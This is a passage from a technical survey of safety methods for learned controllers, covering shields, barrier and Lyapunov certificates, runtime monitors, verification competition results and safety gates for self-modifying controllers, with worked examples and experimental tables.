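| Robot and moving obstacle in a 15 × 9 grid | 0.6 seconds | No violations, but only one of four shielded versions found the best path |
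| Car driving around a block | 2 seconds | No crashes and faster learning, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Water tank | Under 1 second | Same final policy as without a shield, but much sooner |
| Pac-Man maze with one ghost | Under 7 seconds | Cleared the maze in every episode, including the first |
| Seaquest | Not reported | No violations and no change in performance |

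The proof guaranteed the absence of violations in the grid worlds, where the shield's model was exact, so the results for reward and learning speed are more informative. Shielded agents usually learned faster, probably because they wasted fewer attempts on crashes. A heavy penalty for unsafe actions was a poor substitute for a shield. In the 9 × 9 grid, an unshielded agent with such a penalty never reached the maximum reward, although the shielded agent and an unshielded agent with an ordinary penalty both did.

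Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of enforcing safety:

- **Masking** restricts the agent's choice to safe actions, like a pre-shield.
- **Replacement** swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or for a fixed fallback.
- **Projection** swaps it for the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

They used two tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising a simplified drone that moves only in a vertical plane. They ran each method with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, the team could not list all the states, so they computed a set of states from which a controller can always keep the system safe despite bounded disturbances. Before each action, the program computed a region containing every state the system could reach next, and accepted the action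 only if the whole region lay inside the safe set.

None of the three methods produced a violation, while the unshielded agents still had some after they stopped improving. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than the other two. Penalizing each intervention helped both replacement and projection, which then did better than the average unshielded agent. But penalties led to worse paths in the 15 × 9 grid world, so developers have to test which choice suits their task.

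The comparison was also somewhat unfair to masking, because Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a simple version for continuous actions. It allows only a box of actions centred on the middle of the full range, which can exclude many safe actions. They mention a driving study in which the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection.

Their survey includes a useful projection method that combines learning with an exact optimiser. Finding the closest safe action means solving an optimisation problem at every step. In this method, a neural network first predicts the correction and applies it to the action, and the exact optimiser then fixes whatever is still unsafe. A bad prediction makes the optimiser do more work, but it can't let an unsafe action through.

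### Probabilistic shields

A shield computed from a game keeps a drone out of a street if even a rare gust could blow it into a building from every cell along that street. Sometimes no action is safe in this strict sense, and then no such shield exists.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore put probabilities into the model. For each action a, they compute val(a), the lowest probability of breaking the rule that the agent can still achieve after taking a. Let optval be the smallest of these values among the available actions. The shield allows a if

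δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

where the operator chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries a 2% risk, the shield allows risks of up to 4%. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do. When the safest action carries no risk at all, any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries some.

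*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simpler rule that allows an action if the lowest achievable risk over the next h steps is at most a limit ε. Both rules usually cover only a limited number of steps, because an event with a small chance at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

Neither rule limits the total risk. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but nothing makes it do so. Suppose action A is harmless, action B causes an accident 5% of the time, and ε is 10%. The shield allows B at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that chooses B four times has a 19% chance of an accident, and one that chooses it twenty times has a 64% chance.

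*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no repair, including the obvious one of tracking the risk an agent has already taken, can keep both properties of the original shield, a firm safety guarantee and no interference with agents that are already safe. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and one that certainly leads to disaster, and the rule permits a total risk of 50%. An agent that would take the disastrous action in only one of the rooms satisfies the rule, whichever room it is, but an agent that would take it in both has a risk of 100%. In either room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. To rule out the agent with 100% risk, it has to block the disastrous action in at least one room, which interferes with an agent that would take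 that action only there and is therefore safe.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths that the agent didn't take. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield that permits no risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. A third kind starts out strict and allows more as it processes records of what agents did in particular situations. It keeps the pessimistic shield's guarantee and allows much more, but it can need a great many records.

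Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man with a ten-step lookahead. They learned how the ghosts behave by observing them in small mazes. The scores and win rates below are for training, which lasted 300 games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without and with the shield | Games won without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 and 535 | 4% and 84% |
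| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 and 254 | 4% and 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 and −41 | 1% and 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 and 340 | 0% and 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the agent still lost almost every game. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps of foresight are too few to avoid being surrounded. To save computing time, they also calculated the danger from each ghost separately and combined the results. This may have contributed to the losses, because it can underestimate the total danger when the best escape from one ghost leads straight to another.

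In a second task, a forklift had to avoid other forklifts in a warehouse. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more crossings added little.

Allowing a little risk can also improve an agent's performance. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver a package in a light wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. A shield that permitted no risk (ε = 0) sent it on a long detour around the buildings. Shields with limits of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. The agents with these two shields learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the ε = 0 agent, though they had more accidents than the ε = 0 agent.

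### How the number of states grows

Once the game exists, finding its winning region takes time proportional to the game's size. Each feature that matters for safety multiplies that size. Two water tanks that share a supply have 600 × 600 = 360,000 combinations, three have 216 million, and five have about 8 × 10¹³. Current methods can handle billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but realistic tasks may have far more.

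Engineers can often shrink the model by leaving out features that don't affect safety. The full model of a large Pac-Man maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because it records which dots Pac-Man has eaten. The dots don't matter for avoiding ghosts, and without them about 10¹² states remain. Jansen and colleagues then analysed the surroundings of each position separately, in pieces of about a million states. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another approach, which computes the shield while the agent is running instead of beforehand.

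Continuous systems have a similar problem. Krasowski and colleagues report that one general method for computing the safe set, Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability, becomes infeasible with more than four state variables. Even their simplified drone has six. Methods that track simple geometric shapes scale much better, but they can't represent every safe set.

Sensor error makes shielding harder. If the tank's gauge could be off by up to 2 litres either way, a reading of 5 could mean a true level of 3, so the shield could allow closing the valve only at readings of 6 or more, and opening it only at 91 or less. In general, computing the best policy from partial observations is very hard, and some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. A shield can still be safe if it allows only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations,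 but it will block more harmless actions.

### Verifying a robot first and shielding the rest

Shields can also be combined with formal verification. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) does this for robots controlled by foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. These networks are far too large for verification tools, so the design splits the robot's policy in two. A large controller condenses camera images and written instructions into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module with two layers of 32 units uses this list and readings from a few safety sensors, such as distances to nearby obstacles, to choose the action.

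The safety rules refer only to the sensors. For example, if the sensors detect an obstacle within 0.2 metres straight ahead, the module must not choose "forward". The rule must hold for every list of numbers the controller could send, so a controller that misinterprets an image can't invalidate the proof.

Before deployment, a verification tool called ε-ProVe certifies the module as safe on a region of its possible inputs. During operation, the module's actions in this certified region pass unchanged. Outside it, a shield checks each action and replaces any that breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues tested this on four simulated set-ups, one of which used an existing vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained to turn images and instructions into robot movements.

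| Task | Certified share of inputs | Verification time | Actions replaced | Success without and with the shield | Violations without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0.09% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 0.12% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% |
| Indoor robot, VLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 1.13% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% |
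| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 0.74% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% |

The shield rarely intervened, but even rare interventions can lower the success rate substantially. With the VLA, replacing about one action in ninety lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points, while the violations it prevented had affected only 2.7% of episodes. In the simple arena, the shield replaced some actions unnecessarily, since the unshielded agent never went out of bounds. The rule there forbids moving towards a wall that is closer than 10% of the arena's width, but a single step covers only 1%, so the rule also blocks moves that couldn't reach the wall.

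Corsi and colleagues report how long offline verification takes but not how much delay the shield adds to each action. The simulated indoor robot decides every 0.25 seconds and the outdoor one every 0.5 seconds, so the shield would have to finish well within those times.

The certificate is weaker than a proof by an exact verifier because ε-ProVe relies on sampling. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe, and the shield does not act in that unsafe part. A theorem in the paper uses this to limit how often the robot breaks a rule, but the limit depends on how the robot's time is spread over the possible inputs. If the indoor robot with the custom controller encountered all inputs equally often, the limit would be about 0.4%. If it spent all its time in one hundredth of the input space, the limit would rise to at least 39%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.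 The zeros in the table are therefore mainly experimental results.

For rules this simple, a shield that checked every action would close this gap with almost no extra computation, since it only has to compare a few distances with 0.2 metres. Skipping the check saves time mainly when finding a safe replacement is slow, as it can be with continuous actions and many rules. The certified region is still useful because it shows before deployment how much the robot depends on its shield.

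The rules also don't account for later steps the way the water-tank shield does. The indoor robot can only turn left, turn right or go forward, and the rules forbid all three when there are obstacles within 0.2 metres on both its left and right. A shield computed from a game would have kept the robot out of such a place.

A real indoor robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collisions in 5 of 18 runs without it. It reached its goal in 11 runs both with and without the shield. The difference in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance, but 18 runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to about 15% with the shield.

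### When the environment model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that they guarantee safety only in the modelled environment. Suppose higher water pressure lets 3 litres a second into the tank instead of 2. Opening the valve at 93 litres can then bring the level to 102, even though the shield has worked as designed. The game offers no protection here because any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller.

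Sensors can also cause the model to differ from reality. The real robot measures distances with a laser scanner. When a beam returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so an obstacle that reflects no signal looks like open space. The software also averages each distance over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If an obstacle suddenly appears, the average can take up to half a second to fall below 0.2 metres.

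Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable. If an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, no method can tell the two situations apart without information about the environment. They add that the model can be coarse, as the tank example shows.

Engineers can also make the model deliberately cautious. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that includes everything the real system can do, even if it also includes things that never happen. If the tank's model allowed an inflow of 3 litres a second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 90 instead of 93. But too much caution can rule out a shield altogether. If the model allowed an outflow of 2 litres a second, the tank might run dry even with the valve open. Engineers can widen the model until it covers every recording of the real system, but they can't be sure that it covers behaviour they never recorded.

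The system can also check the model during operation. If the tank's reading rises by 3 in one second, the model is wrong, and the system can switch to a fallback such as closing the valve. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that monitors the environment in this way and works with several candidate models. Its guarantee holds as long as at least one of them is correct at all times. A monitor helps only if the first mismatch between the model and the readings appears early enough for the fallback to work.

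Researchers have recently tried to learn the model instead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for probabilistic shields, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses agents that learn from recorded data. A common way to allow for limited data is to replace each probability with a range and plan for the worst value in it. Suppose an action has caused no accident in 200 trials. With 95% confidence, its accident rate is below about 1.5%, so a shield with a limit of 1% would still have to block it. About 300 trials without an accident would be enough to allow it. Someone has to run those trials before the shield can allow the action, and the resulting guarantee is statistical. The convergence proof also no longer applies if the shield keeps changing as it learns, because the proof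 requires the shield's corrections to stay fixed.

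## Barrier and Lyapunov functions: a learned certificate with an exact check

The water-tank shield uses a complete list of the states from which the controller can stay safe. The positions and speeds of a drone or satellite vary continuously, so engineers can't list its safe states and instead describe the safe region with a function. Finding a suitable function is hard, but a neural network can propose one and an exact checker can test it. The network doesn't have to be trusted, because the checker rejects bad proposals and the only loss is time.

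### What the certificate has to satisfy

A barrier function B draws a boundary that the system never crosses. For a system that moves in steps, it must meet three conditions:

- B is at least 0 at every starting state.
- B is below 0 at every unsafe state.
- Whenever B is at least 0, it is still at least 0 one step later.

The last condition concerns a single step, but it applies again after every step, so a system that starts where B ≥ 0 stays there forever and never reaches an unsafe state.

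Suppose a system halves a number x at each step. It starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe. Then B(x) = 1 − |x| is a valid barrier function. It is at least 0 exactly when |x| ≤ 1, and halving any such x gives a state with |x| ≤ 0.5, so the system never leaves |x| ≤ 1.

If the rule is x → 1.2x instead, the checker returns x = 1 as a counterexample. B is 0 there, but the next state is 1.2, where B is −0.2. No other barrier function would work either, because any starting state other than 0 eventually grows past 2.

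For continuous motion, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use a limit on how fast B may fall:

(rate of change of B) + α(B) ≥ 0 wherever B ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B can fall quickly deep inside the region, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it.

A Lyapunov function V is 0 at the system's resting point and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the system comes to rest. For x → 0.5x, V(x) = |x| works. For x → 1.2x, it fails at x = 1, where it rises from 1 to 1.2. A Lyapunov function shows that the system settles down, which a barrier function doesn't. It also supplies barriers, because a system whose V never rises can't leave a region of the form V ≤ c.

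Both kinds of function can be neural networks. The toy barrier is one, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A formal verifier can therefore check whether some x has B(x) ≥ 0 and B(0.5x) < 0 with an ordinary query. In a realistic problem, the verifier treats the certificate, the controller and a model of the system's motion as one network.

### Propose, check, retrain

Training a certificate on sampled states makes violations rare but does not rule them out. Researchers therefore alternate training and verification in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Training produces a candidate certificate, a verifier searches for a state that violates the conditions, and any such state goes into the training data for the next round. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists, or when time runs out.

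Suppose the rule is x → −0.5x and the network proposes the region from −0.2 to 1. The verifier returns x = 1 as a counterexample, because the next state, −0.5, is outside the region. Retraining can remove this violation by shrinking the region to run from −0.2 to 0.4, or by extending it to run from −0.5 to 1. Both regions are valid, but the smaller one leaves the controller much less room.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that this shrinkage can be severe and that the region sometimes disappears. Their certificate is a value function, which gives the worst value a safety constraint will ever take from a given state onwards. The older method computes it on a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. To counter the shrinkage, they look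 for permitted states from which the system enters the region in one step, and train the network to include them. In the example, −0.5 is such a state, because the next state is 0.25.

Two other obstacles limit how many state variables a system can have. Violations become very sparse when there are many variables, so they are hard to find and remove. The verifier's running time also tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, and checking a fairly small network for a four-variable system could take over two hours.

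A freshly trained network usually has a great many violations, and each run of the verifier finds only one. Yang and colleagues therefore first search for violations in batches with a fast method that can miss some, and start the verifier once that search finds hardly any. They also train the networks to have fewer linear pieces, which makes each proof quicker. With these changes they obtained proved certificates for all nine of their control tasks, which have up to six state variables.

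*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses the same loop for a weaker but useful claim. The verifier proves that the learned value function satisfies the governing equations everywhere to within a fixed error, rather than exactly. That error gives guaranteed outer and inner limits on the set of states from which the system could reach danger.

### Results in the verification competition

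Yang and colleagues entered their tasks in the 2025 verification competition as a benchmark called cersyve. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. They are much smaller than an image classifier, but the conditions must hold over the whole range of permitted states, not just near one image. The benchmark supplies two certificates per task, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Kaulen and colleagues report results for 12 cases, six with a valid certificate and six with an invalid one.

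| Tool | Valid certificates proved | Invalid certificates refuted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 120 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 80 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | −40 |

Most of α,β-CROWN's answers took six to nine seconds, including about six seconds of start-up. Refuting a bad certificate was easier than proving a good one. CORA proved all six valid certificates, but on one of the invalid ones it gave an answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the penalty cancelled all the points it had earned. Such an error matters more here than in most uses of a verifier, because the training loop relies on the verifier to catch the network's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly reports no violation, training stops and the bad certificate goes into service.

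A second benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. This is the small benchmark, with six inputs and 275 parameters, on which PyRAT solved only 8 of 80 cases in 2026. In each case, the tool must determine whether the stability conditions hold throughout a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 68 cases and refuted 12, and no other tool scored.

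These sizes give some idea of how far off a barrier function for ACAS Xu might be. Each of the 45 controller networks is more than three times as large as the largest cersyve network, and a proof would also have to cover the switching between them. The number of inputs is not the problem, because an encounter between two aircraft takes about as many numbers to describe as the drone's state.

### Checking only the states ahead

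A full proof covers many states that the system will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the waste with a method that checks points on a grid. If 100 points are enough along each direction, a system with six state variables needs 100⁶, or a trillion, points. Checking along a single path needs only about 100. Nobody can predict the whole path beforehand, but the system can reach only a limited set of states in the next few seconds, so their monitor checks the certificate for just those states during operation.

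At each observation, the monitor works as follows:

1. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within the lookahead time, given known limits on the control inputs. It needs no access to the controller itself.
2. If this region contains no unsafe state, the system carries on.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the barrier's boundary, where B = 0.
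4. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small pieces of the state space. The monitor checks the barrier conditions on the piece it has found, then on neighbouring pieces within reach.
5. If any check fails, it gives a warning, which can trigger a fail-safe such as a backup controller.

Each check must look further ahead than the fail-safe's response time, because the system keeps moving during the calculation. Suppose observations arrive every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 5 seconds to act. A check that starts now may finish just before the next observation, and its result must hold until the following check finishes, which may be 0.2 seconds from now. It must therefore cover 5.2 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if every check finishes within one observation interval, the computed region contains all possible states, and the check on each region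 is exact.

The test case is a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control decision every 0.1 seconds. The table compares a full check beforehand with a monitor that looks 20 seconds ahead, over 323 runs from random starting states.

| Certificate network | Full check beforehand | Monitor's average time per step | Runs with a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Proved in 50 seconds | 4 ms | 0 |
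| 4 layers of 8 units | Proved in 253 seconds | 8 ms | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | No answer after 2 hours | 4 to 8 ms | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Refuted in 6 seconds | 4 to 9 ms | 181 |

The third row shows the monitor's advantage best, because there the monitor found violations in a certificate that the full check could not settle in two hours. With a lookahead of 4 seconds instead of 20, the same certificate failed in only five runs. A satellite can thus fly safely for a while with a faulty certificate if it stays away from the faulty parts.

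However, the measured times are averages, and the proof requires every check to finish within 100 milliseconds. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the boundary, where the monitor has to examine many more pieces. A late answer would also do the most harm there. They add that a fail-safe may not act in time if the system is already close to leaving the region. Another advantage of a full proof is that it comes before launch. With only a monitor, the operators learn during the flight whether they need the fail-safe, which then has to work from wherever the satellite is.

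### A statistical test of the certificate

The lookahead monitor still needs a model to predict the next few seconds. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* by comparing the certificate with what the system actually does.

Their setting involves chance, and their barrier function B has the opposite orientation, so low values mean safe. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 at every unsafe state, and must have an expected value that never rises from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of B at the start. For example, a system that starts at B = 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

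The monitor tests the claim that B doesn't rise on average. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on increases in B. It chooses a stake λ before observing each change in B, then multiplies the money by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change. With λ = 5, an increase from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the money by 1.1, and a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 multiplies it by 0.9. The monitor raises λ when B has recently been climbing, but never sets it above 1/B, so the money can't become negative.

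If the certificate is valid, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. By a standard theorem, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. A monitor that gives an alarm at 20 units therefore gives a false alarm in at most 5% of runs with a valid certificate. This limit covers the whole run, so the operator can check the total after every step and stop at any time. It applies to each run separately, so 100 runs with a valid certificate could still produce about five false alarms.

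This guarantee sets a lower bound on how often the monitor accepts a good certificate (the true acceptance rate), but it does not limit how often the monitor accepts a bad one (the false acceptance rate). In a simulated system whose learned barrier was wrong from the start, 42.9% of runs became unsafe without the monitor. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%, which is still more than half the original rate.

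The monitor did better on a simulated robot arm. Cao and colleagues took a pre-trained vision-language-action model and introduced faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs, but in only 19 when the monitor's alarm was set to lock the brakes. In most of those 19, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the test had accumulated enough evidence. The monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

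To get this result, Cao and colleagues used an alarm threshold that starts low and rises during the run. This catches faults earlier but weakens the guarantee, here by raising the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold and the 10% limit, 40 runs left the workspace instead of 19. Correcting the robot's actions with data from earlier runs reduced the number to one, but that test used the same starting positions as before, so it doesn't show how the corrected robot would perform from new ones.

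### A learned verifier that only gives valid bounds

In the designs above, a network proposes a certificate that may be invalid. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses a form of certificate that is always valid. A fixed formula turns any output of the learned verifier into a correct upper bound, so a badly trained verifier makes the bound looser but still correct.

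A network with one ReLU shows why. Let y = ReLU(x) − x, for x between −1 and 1. The true maximum of y is 1, at x = −1. Write r for the ReLU's output, which lies between 0 and 1, and pretend that r and x can vary independently. Then choose any number λ and compute the largest value of

r − x + λ(ReLU(x) − r).

In the real network r equals ReLU(x), so the term with λ is 0 and the expression equals y. The maximum over independent r and x includes these real cases, so it can't be lower than the true maximum of y. This holds for every λ:

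| λ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| −1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |

If the specification requires y to be at most 1.2, setting λ = 1 proves it, while the other values in the table neither prove nor disprove it. The maximum is also easy to compute, because r and x appear in separate terms.

A real network needs one such multiplier for each value in each layer. An optimiser could search for good multipliers for each image separately, but Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network to predict them from the classifier's internal values and the correct label. Training both networks together also made the classifier easier to verify. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their method matched an earlier method's result in 6 minutes instead of 5 hours, though on slightly faster hardware.

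Dvijotham and colleagues compared their learned verifiers with a baseline that sets every multiplier to 0, which gives the simple interval bounds. The best learned verifiers lowered the proved limit on the error rate under attack from 5.0% to 4.4% on MNIST, from 45.9% to 41.5% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and from 72.2% to 70.8% on CIFAR-10. Part of these small gains may come from the classifiers, since each verifier had its own. Training the classifier to be verifiable mattered far more. For comparable classifiers trained only on attacked images, the proved limit was 100%, which means no guarantee.

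The design nevertheless answers the main objection to learned verifiers. An attacker who fools the verifier network can't make it prove a false property, only fail to prove a true one. Users still have to trust the program that evaluates the formula, including its rounding.

### The comparison with machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians who use AI can divide the work in the same way. An AI finds a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies it. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found proofs for three of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Lean checked every step. Nobody had to trust AlphaProof, because Lean would have rejected a faulty proof.

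Network verifiers are not yet as trustworthy as Lean. Lean's core checker is a small program that applies fixed rules to a finished proof. Most network verifiers output only a verdict, without a proof that such a program could check.

A barrier certificate is a proof about a model of a machine and a list of states that someone has labelled unsafe, and even a perfect checker can't confirm that the model or the list is right. If the toy system becomes dangerous at |x| = 0.8 and not at 2, the proof that x stays within 1 is still correct, but it no longer shows that the system is safe. Mathematicians mostly avoid this problem because a theorem is usually a short statement about objects with agreed definitions, so experts can confirm that the formal version means what it should.

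Engineers can allow for some error in the model by adding an unknown disturbance w at every step, so that x → 0.5x + w. If |w| is at most 0.5, the system still never leaves |x| ≤ 1, and a checker can prove this. If w can reach 0.6, the state x = 1 can lead to 1.1, and the proof fails. The engineers therefore need a reliable limit on w. As with a shield's model, measurements alone can't prove that the limit holds.

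The competition's drone shows how large this gap can be. Its equations of motion involve trigonometric functions, which many verifiers can't handle, so the benchmark replaces them with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The 68 proofs are about that network. Extending them to the drone would require bounding the difference between the network and the drone throughout the region and including that bound in the conditions, as with w. Cao and colleagues' monitor needs no such bound because it tests the certificate on the real machine's movements, but it can detect an error in the model only after the machine has begun to deviate from the model.

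## A self-modifying controller: learned gates tested against a sound verifier and a shield

A controller that keeps changing its own parameters must be checked again after every change, so even a gate that rarely errs can let many unsafe changes through over time. Arsenios Scrivens studied this case in two 2026 papers, one theoretical and one experimental, and concluded that such gates should use verification instead of classification. The theory contains a useful bound, but the experiments gave the sound verifier a much easier task than the learned gates.

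### Two demands on the gate

At step n the controller proposes a change and the gate accepts or rejects it. Let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate at that step and Tₙ its true acceptance rate. Scrivens requires that

Σδₙ is finite and ΣTₙ is infinite.

The first sum is the expected number of false acceptances if every step brings an unsafe change. If it is finite, the gate will almost certainly make only finitely many false acceptances, however long it runs. The second sum is the expected number of useful acceptances if every step brings a safe change. The second demand therefore rules out a gate that gradually stops accepting anything. An acceptance counts as useful if the change is safe, even if it doesn't improve the controller.

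A gate with a constant false acceptance rate fails the first demand, even if the rate is one in a million. The operator must therefore keep making the gate stricter, and a stricter gate also accepts fewer useful modifications.

### How the two rates are linked

A classifier classifies each change using an observation x, such as a list of statistics about the new parameters. Let ℓ(x) be how many times more likely x is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. The true acceptance rate T is then the average of ℓ(x) over all unsafe changes, with those the gate rejects counted as 0. If ℓ never exceeds some number M, then T ≤ Mδ, where δ is the false acceptance rate, so a finite total of false acceptances implies a finite total of useful ones.

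Often ℓ has no upper limit. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* therefore uses Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product:

T ≤ C · δ^β, with β = 1 − 1/α and C = (average of ℓ^α over unsafe changes)^(1/α).

Here α can be any number above 1 for which the average is finite. Suppose the observation is a single number that follows a bell curve for safe changes and another for unsafe ones, with averages one standard deviation apart. With α = 2, the bound is T ≤ 1.65√δ. A gate that accepts one unsafe change in 10,000 can then accept at most 1.65% of the safe ones. (The exact maximum is 0.33%.)

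If the false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, with p > 1, its total is finite, and the bound makes Tₙ at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). If α can be large enough that pβ > 1, the useful acceptances also have a finite total, so the gate fails the second demand.

The theorem does not cover rates that fall more slowly but still have a finite total, such as a multiple of 1/(n (ln n)²). With the two bell curves, the best classifier on that schedule has an infinite total of useful acceptances, so it meets both demands, although the acceptances accumulate very slowly. For bell curves, therefore, a classifier's progress must be slow but need not end.

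### Learned gates on a small robot

The main test system is a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. A controller is unsafe if the robot's centre enters an obstacle during a fixed set of simulated runs. Each proposed change adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01 to every parameter, and about 19% of these changes leave a safe controller safe.

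Scrivens tested three purpose-built gates over 500 steps. A small network trained once on 200 examples accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. A version retrained every 50 steps rejected every change after step 42. The third gate combined a barrier function with an adaptive boundary and accepted 9% of unsafe changes but only 5% of safe ones.

Another fifteen configurations, each trained on 1,000 examples, bring the total to eighteen. They include logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests, support vector machines and deep networks, and use all 240 parameters, 13 summary statistics, or both. Each made between 49 and 89 false acceptances in total, and between 64 and 112 useful ones. A deep network that fitted its training data perfectly made 52 false acceptances and 66 useful ones, so it had mostly memorised its examples.

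Five classifiers did no better on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks were controlling a reaching arm, a swimmer and a running robot, with controllers of 496 to 1,824 parameters. A change counted as safe if the average reward stayed above a threshold. On the running robot, all five classifiers accepted unsafe changes more readily than safe ones.

These classifiers were poor, but we can learn little about how poor from their failure on the two demands, because a fixed classifier with any constant error rate would fail the first. In a synthetic test with well-separated classes, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of safe cases and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and Scrivens counted this as a failure too.

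### The shield with partial and full access

Scrivens also tested three gates adapted from safe reinforcement learning. One of them, called a shield, checks changes to the controller instead of single actions, and rejects a change if the new controller breaks a constraint in simulation. The gates evaluated each change from incomplete simulations when they had partial access, and could use the complete safety test when they had full access.

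| Gate | False and useful acceptances, partial access | False and useful acceptances, full access |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 17 and 49 | 0 and 37 |
| Lyapunov-style | 34 and 108 | 52 and 37 |
| Shield | 54 and 146 | 0 and 78 |
| Ball verifier, changes of the same size | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Ball verifier, much smaller changes | 0 and 500 | 0 and 500 |

With full access, the shield made no false acceptances because it ran the test that defines safety, which took 410 milliseconds per change. Scrivens did not test a shield that blocks unsafe actions, so the results don't show how one would have performed.

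### The ball verifier

The ball verifier starts from a controller θ₀ that has passed the full safety test. Suppose the robot's path stays at least a distance m, the safety margin, from every obstacle. Suppose also that changing the parameters by a distance d moves the path by at most L × d, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A change shorter than m/L then moves the path by less than m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle. The verifier accepts exactly these changes:

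accept θ if ‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the radius is 0.0073. Measuring the length of a change takes about 0.01 milliseconds. The guarantee covers only the 100 pairs of starting and target positions in the safety test.

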